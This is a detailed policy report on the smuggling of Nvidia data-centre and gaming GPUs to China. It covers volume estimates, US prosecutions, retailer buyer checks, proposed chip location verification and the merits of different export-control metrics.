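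The report also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported Nvidia hardware worth $4.6 billion, according to earlier reporting by Bloomberg and The New York Times. C4ADS added evidence that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg had counted at least 136,000 GPUs in the company's imports, or about $34,000 each, so these were data-centre chips. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

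The other 50,000 could have been in storage, in transit or in China. US agencies have investigated since 2024 without publishing proof that the chips were smuggled, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Bloomberg finding that the imports continued. On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, citing a significant risk of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

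Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese video game company, but nothing in the published evidence connects it with gaming cards.

### Estimates of the total volume

Several groups have tried to estimate how many restricted chips reached China:

| Source | Covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
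| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| US officials, quoted by Bloomberg | In China, July 2025 | 25,000 chips | None given |

An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100 in dense 8-bit throughput. A B200 counts as more than two H100-equivalents, and an A100 as about a third of one.

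CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) extrapolates from known cases. CNAS modelled small orders through shell companies and large ones through cloud companies, chose a plausible range for each unknown, and ran the calculation many times with random values from those ranges. As a check, it searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, since several sellers may advertise the same chips.

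Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. First, Epoch added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number to account for allegations that may be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is detected, and got 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles in a year and got 700,000. The headline figure is a weighted average of the two estimates.

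The estimated total depends most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent possible, and that range alone changes the total by a factor of eight. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged chips in its case list, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing GPUs went to China.

The officials' figure of 25,000 is probably too low. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. At the average price in Epoch AI's list, that is about 16,000 chips from a single scheme. The Financial Times also found evidence of $1 billion in sales over about three months that year, with the B200 as the most sought-after chip. Its article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* mentions gaming cards only in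 passing, as RTX 5090s advertised on Chinese social media alongside H100s and H200s.

None of these estimates includes a separate figure for gaming cards, and every case in Epoch AI's list that names a model involves data-centre chips. Epoch AI counts an RTX 4090 as a third of an H100, so about 2 million of them would match the central estimate. If the factory that dismantled 4,000 cards in a month had kept up that pace for a year, its output would have equalled 16,000 H100s, or 2.4 per cent of the estimate, and the output of ten such factories would have equalled almost a quarter. Nobody knows how many such factories there are, or what share of their cards entered China legally.

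H100 equivalents based on arithmetic speed are a poor measure of gaming cards. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that arithmetic speed leaves out memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software. An RTX 5090 is worth 0.42 of an H100 by arithmetic speed, 0.53 by memory bandwidth and about a seventh by the speed of its links to other chips.

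## Prosecutions and checks on buyers in the United States

Gaming cards have come up in two US criminal cases about hardware smuggled to China, although data-centre hardware seems to account for most of the money in both. Prosecutors built these cases on invoices, packing lists, payments and messages, but a card sold in a shop leaves far fewer records. Around the start of October 2026, the computer retailer Micro Center began asking RTX 5090 buyers for identification and a signed promise to keep the card in the country.

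### The ALX Solutions case

In August 2025 US authorities arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang over exports by ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, they were charged with violating the Export Control Reform Act, an offence with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors allege that the pair sent chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China between October 2022 and July 2025 without the required licences.

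According to the complaint, ALX sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Those companies never paid ALX, which instead received money from firms in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators searched ALX's office and seized the defendants' phones, and they say the phones contained messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia.

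The press release names no gaming card, and its description of the chip as the "most powerful GPU chip on the market" fits the H100. Court documents cited in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* allege that a December 2024 shipment checked by US customs contained both H100s and RTX 4090s. Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld identifies the gaming cards as a model sold by PNY, an American card maker.

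The date of that shipment matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not restrict the RTX 4090 until November 2023, more than a year into the period the complaint covers. According to the complaint, ALX never applied for a licence.

Neither news report gives the number of RTX 4090s. At list price, 1,000 of them would have cost about $1.6 million, so even a large number could have been a small share of the total value. The larger sums concern data-centre hardware. Freifeld reports that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from the server maker Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024, declaring that the users were in Singapore and Japan. One 2023 invoice, for more than $28.4 million, named a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not confirm that the goods had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the address given.

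These are all allegations. A judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond, set a detention hearing for Yang and scheduled the arraignment for 11 September 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's release, last updated in November 2025, mentions no plea or verdict.

### The Earthmade Computer case

The second case is much larger. On 29 September 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company in City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Agents arrested Lui two days later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest, and *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) lists the three counts:

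- conspiracy to violate export control law, with a maximum sentence of 20 years
- conspiracy to commit money laundering, also 20 years
- outbound smuggling, 10 years

Prosecutors allege that Lui and others bought servers containing controlled GPUs in 2023 and 2024. They say the group gave American manufacturers false documents about the final customers, shipped the servers to Malaysia and Singapore, and then sent them on to China. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not require a licence at the time. Two Malaysian companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

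The indictment alleges that in January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list showed that they contained GPUs that needed a licence for export to China. Two months later, prosecutors say, one of the group told a Malaysian government official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

These servers cost about $281,000 each, or roughly $35,000 per GPU if each held eight. That is in the price range of data-centre GPUs and more than 20 times the list price of an RTX 4090.

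Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA smuggling scheme*, reports that both gaming cards are named in the case. Prosecutors date the smuggling to 2023 and 2024, but the RTX 5090 only went on sale on 30 January 2025, so the reference to it must concern something else, perhaps Earthmade's other business. The RTX 4090 fits the dates, but Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, describes only servers, and there is no public figure for the gaming cards' share of the $300 million. The case is therefore weak evidence of large-scale smuggling of gaming cards.

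Some official statements also go beyond the published details of the indictment. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government, but the published details describe the buyer of the 27 servers only as a company or person based in China. The arraignment was due within a day of the arrest, and reports from that week mention no plea.

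### What Micro Center asks of buyers

A Reddit user who had bought a prebuilt gaming PC with an RTX 5090 gave the first account of Micro Center's new form. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026) reports that the store manager asked the customer to fill in the form and let staff scan a driving licence, and said the procedure had been in place for two days.

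Buyers must provide their name, phone number and photo identification on the form. Morales (2026), in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, adds that they must disclose where they will install the card. They declare that they are buying the product for their own personal or business use in the United States, or that they have correctly named the person who will use it. They also promise that it will not leave the country for any destination or reason.

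The promise to Micro Center is stricter than the export rules. An American who moves to Britain can take an RTX 5090 along without notifying BIS, but doing so would break the promise. Selling the card to a neighbour, who signs nothing, seems to be allowed as long as the sale does not cause the card to leave the country.

TechSpot raises this problem too, asking what happens if an owner sells the computer years later and the next owner sends it abroad, or if someone steals it. It also doubts that the form is enforceable. One person on the Reddit thread claimed that Micro Center refuses to sell an RTX 5090 to anyone who has ever bought one there, and another reported the same experience. If that is the chain's policy, a customer whose card breaks would have to buy a replacement elsewhere, when a new one usually costs more than $7,000.

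Micro Center's reasons are harder to establish because the public account of them comes from a store manager quoted by a customer. The company has an interest in not appearing to supply smugglers. A limit on repeat purchases would also stop ordinary resellers from buying up scarce stock, a purpose unrelated to China. The form appeared within days of the Earthmade indictment, but no published evidence connects the two.

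### Does the law require the form?

TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) says the paperwork follows federal guidance on diversion (the unauthorised rerouting of goods), but that the declaration does not appear to be a federal requirement. That fits the rules, because a sale from an American shop to a customer who will use the card in America is not an export. The shop therefore needs no licence and does not have to notify anyone.

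The shop does have one duty under the export regulations, which bar anyone from selling a controlled product knowing that a violation is about to occur in connection with it. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the rule by ignoring obvious signs. The shop should be suspicious if a customer orders 40 RTX 5090s for delivery to a freight company that serves Hong Kong, but it has no reason to suspect a customer who buys one gaming PC and carries it to a car.

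In guidance on diversion published in May 2025, BIS advised companies that sell advanced chips to new customers, especially foreign ones, to look into who owns the customer and to ask for a certificate naming the end user and the intended use. Micro Center's form is a simple version of such a certificate. These steps are not compulsory, and they are mainly useful for checking business customers, because a shop can look up when a company was founded and who owns it but can find little about an individual who wants a GPU for gaming.

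The form could still have some legal value. A criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act requires proof that the person acted wilfully, and a smuggler who has signed a page about exports will find it difficult to claim ignorance of the restriction. Ignorance is otherwise a believable defence in this business, since Gamers Nexus met a trader who had to ask whether the RTX 5090 was banned. The form also gives Micro Center evidence that it had no reason to suspect a particular buyer.

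### Checking a server order and checking a single card

A company that sells servers by contract knows a good deal about its customer from the purchase order, the delivery address and usually a continuing relationship, because the customer will want support and spare parts. It can also afford to investigate. If a site visit costs $10,000, it adds 0.13 per cent to an order like Earthmade's $7.6 million, but it would cost more than a single RTX 5090.

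If the charges are true, checks on buyers have failed repeatedly. An Nvidia spokesperson told the BBC that the company sells to well-known partners who help ensure that sales comply with the rules, and that "even relatively small exporters and shipments" receive thorough scrutiny. But ALX, which had three known employees, allegedly obtained more than 200 H100s by naming false customers. The official who looked for one of those customers could not find it.

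More elaborate checks can fail too. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an inspection in August 2025 at which Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also cite a recording from that December in which Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Wally Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder charged in the same case, pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

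Those inspections did not keep the servers out of China, but they forced the smugglers to stage a deception that involved many people and left evidence. Micro Center's form creates much less risk for a smuggler. The buyer signs once, and nobody visits their home to check for the card.

Tracing a card back to its first buyer would also be difficult. If US investigators found an RTX 5090 in Shenzhen and Micro Center had recorded its serial number, the original buyer could still have sold it legally to someone else in America. Workshops that rebuild cards for AI companies also sell off the original board and cooler, which usually carry the serial number.

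A limit of one card per customer would probably do more than the declaration. If each of the 27 Earthmade servers held eight H100s, a smuggler would need about 510 RTX 5090s to match their combined total processing performance (TPP) and, under a strict limit, 510 buyers with valid identification. Recruiting them would be slow and expensive, and any of them might reveal the scheme. The limit wouldn't stop someone from sending two or three cards to a relative, but shipments of that size matter little to China's AI industry.

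The larger weakness is that Micro Center is one chain in one country. If buying there became too troublesome, a professional smuggler could buy from shops abroad or from private sellers, as the smuggler Gamers Nexus filmed did. Smugglers also had little reason to buy cards from American shops in autumn 2026, when asking prices in Shenzhen were no higher than in the United States.

Identity checks take gamers a few minutes at the counter and leave a copy of their identification in the retailer's files. The burden on each person is small, but nearly everyone who bears it has no intention of exporting anything. Customers who place large server orders are probably much more likely to plan to divert the goods, and each diverted order matters far more.

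### Nvidia's checks on its own customers

Nvidia can tighten control earlier in the supply chain, and it reportedly cut its list of authorised customers in Asia in July 2026. Removing a doubtful company from the list makes it harder for that company to get servers, because few suppliers can deliver hundreds of them. A gaming card, however, usually passes from Nvidia to a card maker, a distributor and a shop before reaching its user. Nvidia can refuse to supply a distributor that sends whole pallets to China, but it does not know who buys the cards at retail.

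Nvidia's threat to withhold support and updates from diverted products is also weaker for gaming cards, because anyone can download GeForce drivers from its website.

EconoTimes reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a new compliance officer, who will report to its chief executive and board. At the time, Congress was questioning the company about its business with China. The appointment may improve Nvidia's screening of large customers, the customers it knows most about and can influence most.

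### Would a location check cover gaming cards?

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House that month. As introduced, the Senate bill would require a chip to have a means of verifying its location before anyone exports it. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted.

The bill defines the chips it covers by their entries in the control list, chiefly 3A090 and the parallel entries for computers. It has no separate exemption for gaming products, so it would cover the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. It would not cover the RTX 5090D V2, which is exempt from 3A090, even though Nvidia makes that card for China.

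A location check can time how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between the server and the card. If the reply arrives after 30 milliseconds, the card is within 3,000 kilometres of the server. A card in Shenzhen, about 11,600 kilometres from a server in Los Angeles, would need at least about 116 milliseconds to reply. A slow home connection can make a card seem farther away, but a smuggler cannot make it seem closer without stealing the key or relaying the random number to a card that is nearby.

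This method suits data centres better than homes. A cloud company can agree in its contract to keep its chips responding, and the seller can investigate if a thousand of them stop. A gaming card may stop responding because its owner has switched the computer off for the summer, plays offline or has put the card in a drawer. With millions of cards in private hands, a missing response would be very weak evidence of smuggling, and officials could not follow up each case.

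The bill leaves another gap because its requirement applies before export, so a card meant for an American shop would not need the feature. Cards that smugglers buy at retail in the United States would have it only if Nvidia built it into every RTX 5090. That would be the simplest way to manufacture them, but American gamers would then own cards that can report their location.

Nvidia has objected most strongly to a different idea, a kill switch that would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* covers the company's rejection of such switches alongside the ALX arrests. A location check need not be able to disable a chip, but it could still hurt sales in China, where the internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. A Chinese gamer who bought an RTX 5090 under an approved notification would have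 a card that reports its location to a foreign company, and might well prefer a V2.

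## What each metric catches and misses

Of the metrics the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used to define AI chips, interconnect bandwidth most cleanly separates Nvidia's gaming cards from its large AI chips, but BIS dropped it as a threshold in 2023. Total processing performance (TPP), the metric BIS has relied on most, ranks some gaming cards above AI chips. The RTX 4090 scores higher than the A100, and the RTX 4080 scores higher than the H20. This overlap matters less if gaming cards are worth controlling anyway, but experts disagree on whether they are.

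### Ten products under four tests

The table applies four tests to the same hardware. The April 2025 limits, which Intel reportedly gave its Chinese customers for chips such as its Gaudi series, come from TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025). The last column applies the 2023 thresholds to every product as if its maker sold it for data centres. The figures come from datasheets and published die sizes. "Links" means NVLink and PCIe combined.

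| Product | TPP | Density | Memory (GB/s) | Links (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test | April 2025 limits | 2023 test without data-centre criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 1,555 | 664 | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 528 | – | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 1,028 | – | – | Licence | – |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 1,028 | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |
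| RTX 4080 | 3,119 | 8.2 | 717 | 64 | – | – | – | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 1,008 | 64 | – | Notification | – | Licence |
| RTX 4090D | 4,708 | 7.7 | 1,008 | 64 | – | – | – | Licence |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 1,792 | 128 | – | Notification | Licence | Licence |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 6.3 | 1,792 | 128 | – | – | Licence | Licence |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 1,344 | 128 | – | – | – | Licence |

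The 2022 test covers none of the six gaming cards and only two of the four data-centre chips. The 2023 test covers three of the data-centre chips, along with the RTX 4090 and 5090. Only the April 2025 limits cover all four data-centre chips. They would also cover the RTX 5090D, which the 2023 test exempts, but not the RTX 4090, for which exporters must notify BIS.

The last column shows how much the 2023 test depends on the data-centre criterion. Without that criterion, every gaming card in the table would need a full licence, while the H20, a data-centre chip, would still face no requirement. The RTX 5070, a card well below the top of the range that Nvidia launched in 2025 at $549, would also need a licence because it has a TPP of 1,976 and a density of about 7.5.

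### Which metric separates gaming from AI hardware

| Metric | Four data-centre chips | Six gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 to 15,832 | 3,119 to 6,704 |
| Density | 2.9 to 19.4 | 6.3 to 8.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,555 to 4,800 | 717 to 1,792 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 528 to 1,028 | 64 to 128 |

No single limit on TPP or density can separate these two groups. Their memory bandwidth ranges barely overlap, and only because the RTX 5090 and 5090D have faster memory than the original A100. Their interconnect bandwidth ranges are far apart, so any limit between about 130 and 528 gigabytes per second would sort all ten products correctly.

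The gap reflects a real difference in use. Games don't need fast links between chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* explains that training does.

A limit on the sum of memory and interconnect bandwidth would also have worked if BIS had set it at 2,000 gigabytes per second instead of the reported 1,700. The A100 reaches 2,219 and the RTX 5090 only 1,920. That margin is thin, though, and the next generation of gaming cards could easily close it.

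Bandwidth limits do not reliably separate gaming cards from data-centre cards that share their design. The L40S has the same GPU design as the RTX 4090, the same PCIe connection and slightly slower memory, so a bandwidth limit that exempts the RTX 4090 also exempts the L40S. The L40S datasheet lists somewhat higher throughput and 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the RTX 4090's 24, but none of the four tests limits memory capacity. This overlap is the best argument for a criterion based on how a company sells its product.

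Part of the problem with TPP is how BIS picks the score. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) calculates the RTX 4090's TPP as 5,285 from its 16-bit speed of 330 trillion operations per second, the same score as at 8 bits. The card reaches that speed only if it also keeps its running totals in 16 bits. Training normally uses 32-bit totals, because rounding errors would otherwise build up over thousands of additions, and in that mode the RTX 4090 runs at half speed, while the A100 does not slow down.

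If BIS counted only 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit totals, the A100 would still score 4,992, but the RTX 4090 would score about 2,640 and the RTX 5090 about 3,350. The existing threshold of 4,800 would then exempt every gaming card in the table and still cover the A100, H800 and H200. It would also cover the L40S, which Nvidia doesn't slow down as it does the gaming cards. The H20 would remain below the threshold. The weakness of this measure is that Nvidia could stop slowing the gaming cards down.

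The 2023 metrics also apply to chips other than GPUs. CSET's *A Growing Yard* describes how chip designers are adding matrix-multiplication units to ordinary processors (CPUs), partly because moving data to and from a separate AI chip takes time and makes the code harder to write. As a result, the controls have begun to cover some CPUs.

### What it costs to get under a limit

An ideal limit would force designers to reduce a GPU's AI performance but not its gaming performance. Nvidia's products for China show how close each metric comes to this ideal.

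A gaming card can lose some throughput with little effect on games. The RTX 5090D has 29 per cent less TPP than the RTX 5090 and should run most games as fast. But the cut also had little effect on its text generation for a single user, which depends on memory. The H20 took a much larger cut, with 85 per cent less throughput than the H100, and remained a strong chip for inference.

Memory bandwidth comes closer to the ideal of a metric that restricts AI while sparing games. Cutting the RTX 5090D V2's bandwidth by a quarter reduced frame rates in games by about 1 per cent and the maximum speed of text generation by 25 per cent. To bring the H20 under 1,400 gigabytes per second, Nvidia would have had to remove about two-thirds of its bandwidth, which is the main reason to buy the chip. Such a cut slows training less than text generation, so a limit on memory bandwidth alone would still allow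 a chip with high throughput and slow memory.

A limit on interconnect bandwidth doesn't affect gaming cards, because games don't use that bandwidth. But an AI chip's maker can reduce it to comply without changing the rest of the design, as Nvidia did with the H800. DeepSeek then made up for much of the lost bandwidth in software.

Some of the handicap on gaming cards is in software. According to Gupta and colleagues, Nvidia's drivers stop cards such as the RTX 4090 from sending data directly to one another, so the data must pass through the computer's main memory. In 2024 a start-up called Tiny Corp. released a modified driver that allows direct transfers. This removes a step that slowed clusters of gaming cards, though it doesn't make the PCIe connection itself any faster.

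Density is the most expensive limit to meet, because a designer who wants to keep throughput has to use more silicon. That is why each H20 takes up as much factory capacity as an H100. Gaming cards avoid most of this cost only because of the exemption. If BIS applied the density thresholds to the RTX 5090, whose die is about 750 square millimetres, Nvidia would have to cut the card's TPP by 64 per cent, to below 2,400, to avoid both a licence and a notification. That is roughly the level of the RTX 3090 from 2020. For the smaller RTX 4080, the limit would be 1,600, about half its present score. Cuts of that size would probably slow the AI upscaling that games now use.

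### What an inspector can check

TPP is the easiest metric to work out on paper, at least for a GPU. One commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that a programmable chip's calculating ability depends on how the user configures it. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered writing a practical guide but decided to simplify the calculation instead.

Memory bandwidth is easier to check on the hardware. An inspector can take the cooler off a graphics card, count the memory chips and read their markings, then multiply the number of chips by the speed of each. A short test program confirms the result. An inspector can also see that an NVLink connector is missing, but not that the NVLink speed has been reduced, because the chip looks the same from outside.

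Calculating density requires a second measurement, the area of the logic silicon. Removing a gaming card's cooler exposes the die, so it is easy to measure. A package with several dies is harder because the rule counts only logic dies with non-planar transistors, and an inspector can't identify the transistor type without laboratory equipment.

A speed test of an RTX 5090D would measure the reduced throughput but wouldn't show whether modified firmware could restore the rest. The missing memory on the V2 is better evidence of a limit that is hard to reverse, since a buyer would have to add four chips and re-enable the memory channels that Nvidia disabled. Chinese workshops can solder on the chips, but whether they could re-enable the channels depends on how Nvidia disabled them.

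The data-centre criterion is the hardest to verify because it isn't a measurement. A company can honestly market cards for gaming while its customers put thousands of them in servers.

### How fast each limit goes out of date

A fixed number covers more products as hardware improves. How quickly this happens depends on which products one looks at:

| Metric | RTX 4090 (2022) to RTX 5090 (2025) | A100 (2020) to B300 (2025) |
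|---|---|---|
| TPP | 1.3 times | 11 times |
| Density | 1.03 times | About 6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 2 times | About 3 times |

For data-centre chips, TPP has grown fastest by far. A threshold set at the A100's level now covers chips with a tenth of the performance of Nvidia's best. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says the B30A, a cut-down chip that Nvidia hoped to sell to China, would have exceeded the current performance thresholds by more than 18 times. That multiple seems to refer to the lowest TPP threshold, 1,600, and would be about six for the 4,800 threshold.

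For gaming cards the order is reversed, and a bandwidth limit would have gone out of date sooner than a TPP limit. A memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second exempted every card in the RTX 40 series but covered the top card of the next series. PCIe speed doubles with each version of the standard, so an interconnect limit of 200 would cover gaming cards as soon as they adopt the next version. One generation is weak evidence, however. Between the RTX 3090 and 4090, TPP more than doubled, while memory bandwidth rose by less than 10 per cent and interconnect bandwidth fell.

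Shorter number formats, by contrast, make a fixed limit more lenient. A TPP of 4,800 allows 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits but 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. A card with 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth can generate at most 10 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits, and 40 at 4 bits. In both cases, a card just under the limit becomes about four times as useful to anyone whose model tolerates the lower precision.

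New number formats can also raise a chip's TPP without speeding up work in older formats, as 4-bit arithmetic does for the B300. The RTX 5090 also supports 4-bit arithmetic, but its TPP is the same at 4 bits as at 8.

Limits also change for political reasons. The January 2026 rule raised the maximum performance at which BIS will consider sales to China to more than four times the licensing threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a broader willingness to "trade strict exclusion for managed access".

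### The case for controlling gaming cards

IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* contains the most detailed argument for concern. It simulates three scenarios up to 2035 in which Chinese buyers systematically stockpile gaming cards. In the first, they import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter rules. In the second, they spend heavily and keep full access to the market, which IAPS considers implausible and uses as an upper bound. In the third, better enforcement forces them to rely partly on smuggling.

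IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number by about two-thirds. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. But IAPS expected data-centre GPUs to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. After interviewing experts in distributed computing, it thought a large engineering effort could solve the practical problems, such as bulky coolers and driver restrictions.

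IAPS estimated that such a stockpile could be used to quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Within five years, it could supply the computing power IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, then unreleased. But it would amount to a fifth or less of the computing power from China's own AI chips, and it would not be enough to keep up with the best American models.

A rough calculation supports the claim that the number of cards matters. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. An RTX 5090 performs at most about 210 trillion 16-bit operations per second when it adds up the results in 32-bit precision. If a cluster reached 30 per cent of that speed, about 11,000 cards could train the model in two months. If slow links between cards limited it to 10 per cent, it would need about 34,000. A large company could acquire either number, although no published case shows a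 model of that size being trained on gaming cards.

Gaming cards' cost advantage has shrunk since IAPS wrote. At its list price of $1,999, an RTX 5090 has over six times as much TPP per dollar as an H200 at $30,000. At the $8,000 that sellers in Shenzhen asked in autumn 2026, the ratio falls to 1.6. At that price, the H200 is the better buy for training with 32-bit accumulation, even before accounting for the gaming card's slow links. Gaming cards still offer about 40 per cent more memory bandwidth per dollar, so they make more sense for inference.

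The stockpile also looks smaller next to other sources of chips. A million RTX 5090s would equal about 420,000 H100s in dense 8-bit throughput. BIS approved the sale of more than twice that number of AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, though few of them had arrived by the summer. IAPS itself says that Chinese buyers would have little reason to buy gaming cards if they could get enough domestic chips.

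Even so, IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and gaming products for now, because GPU designers could work around every technical definition it knew of. It recommended that BIS monitor the flow of gaming cards, demand better checks on buyers, and refuse the licence exception for any future card well suited to large AI jobs. It also suggested that manufacturers make the two kinds of product more distinct and void the warranty of cards found in data centres in countries of concern.

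### The case for exempting them

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach the opposite conclusion, that powerful gaming cards could probably be exempt from their proposed hardware requirement for a possible international agreement on AI. Under their proposal, each AI chip would carry a secure "guarantee processor" that could prove to other countries what the chip had been used for, or stop it from breaking agreed rules.

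They do not claim that gaming cards are too weak. They write that Nvidia's best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre GPUs and may be better value. Their argument is about who could use the cards, and for what:

- **Small amounts per user.** A criminal group could get hold of a few cards for fine-tuning or inference, but training a very powerful model across many home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. A state or large company that gathered enough cards to matter would attract attention, and the larger its share of the market, the more obvious the effort would be.
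- **Large existing stocks.** People already own huge numbers of uncontrolled cards, and recalling them would be impractical. New restrictions would therefore do little to stop someone who needs only a few.
- **High costs.** The benefit would probably not justify the administrative work, the harm to trade and the loss of access to computing for ordinary users.

Aarne and Petrie would make the exemption conditional on reasonable efforts to make gaming cards less useful in large systems and to prevent stockpiling. Distributors might have to show that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. Governments could also place a small tax on fast networking or general programmability to encourage manufacturers to sell locked-down products like game consoles.

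Two of their assumptions do not hold for US export controls today. They assume an agreement that includes inspections of data centres, which would reveal a large cluster of gaming cards, but the United States has no right to inspect data centres in China. They also assume that guarantee processors would keep the weights of powerful models out of malicious hands, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run its models.

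The argument about existing stocks is strong for small users and weaker for bulk buyers. A company that wants 10,000 identical cards can't easily collect them from gamers' computers, so restrictions on new sales do make them harder to get. The number of cards one buyer holds matters more than the performance of each. On bulk buying, Aarne and Petrie are closer to IAPS than their conclusions suggest, since both worry mainly about stockpiling.

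Neither TPP nor any other property of a single card measures how many cards a buyer acquires. License Exception NAC gives BIS some of this information, because the exporter has to tell BIS about each purchase order, and BIS can treat an order from a chain of shops differently from one from a cloud company. But the procedure covers only cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The RTX 5090D V2 falls below that threshold, so an AI company can order any number of them without anyone notifying BIS.

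### "Whack-a-Chip" and the replies to it

Gupta and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, reject hardware thresholds altogether. They argue that manufacturers respond to each new threshold by making something just below it, Chinese companies use that product to build good models, and the government then has to write another threshold. The RTX 4090D is one of their examples. They cite a value of 240.3 billion yuan ($33.3 billion) for the Chinese gaming hardware market in 2023. They argue that lowering the TPP limit to cover everything useful would be very costly for American companies and leave other routes open, including stockpiling, smuggling and renting chips abroad.

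Their main evidence is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024 and, according to its documentation, trained on H20s. They list the methods that made this possible. Like DeepSeek-V3, the model uses a mixture of experts. Tencent trained it largely in a 16-bit format and used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software to divide its weights and other training data among many GPUs, so no single chip had to hold everything.

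*Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, which two of the same writers published in Tech Policy Press a year earlier, in September 2023, was more hopeful. It described gaps in the thresholds as a loophole that better technical analysis could help close.

The Tencent case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published training instructions cover only fine-tuning. Even if Tencent used H20s throughout, the H20 has more memory and memory bandwidth than an H100, and its links are equally fast. The case therefore shows that a rule based on TPP and density missed a very capable chip, not that every rule would miss it, since the H20 far exceeds the April 2025 limits.

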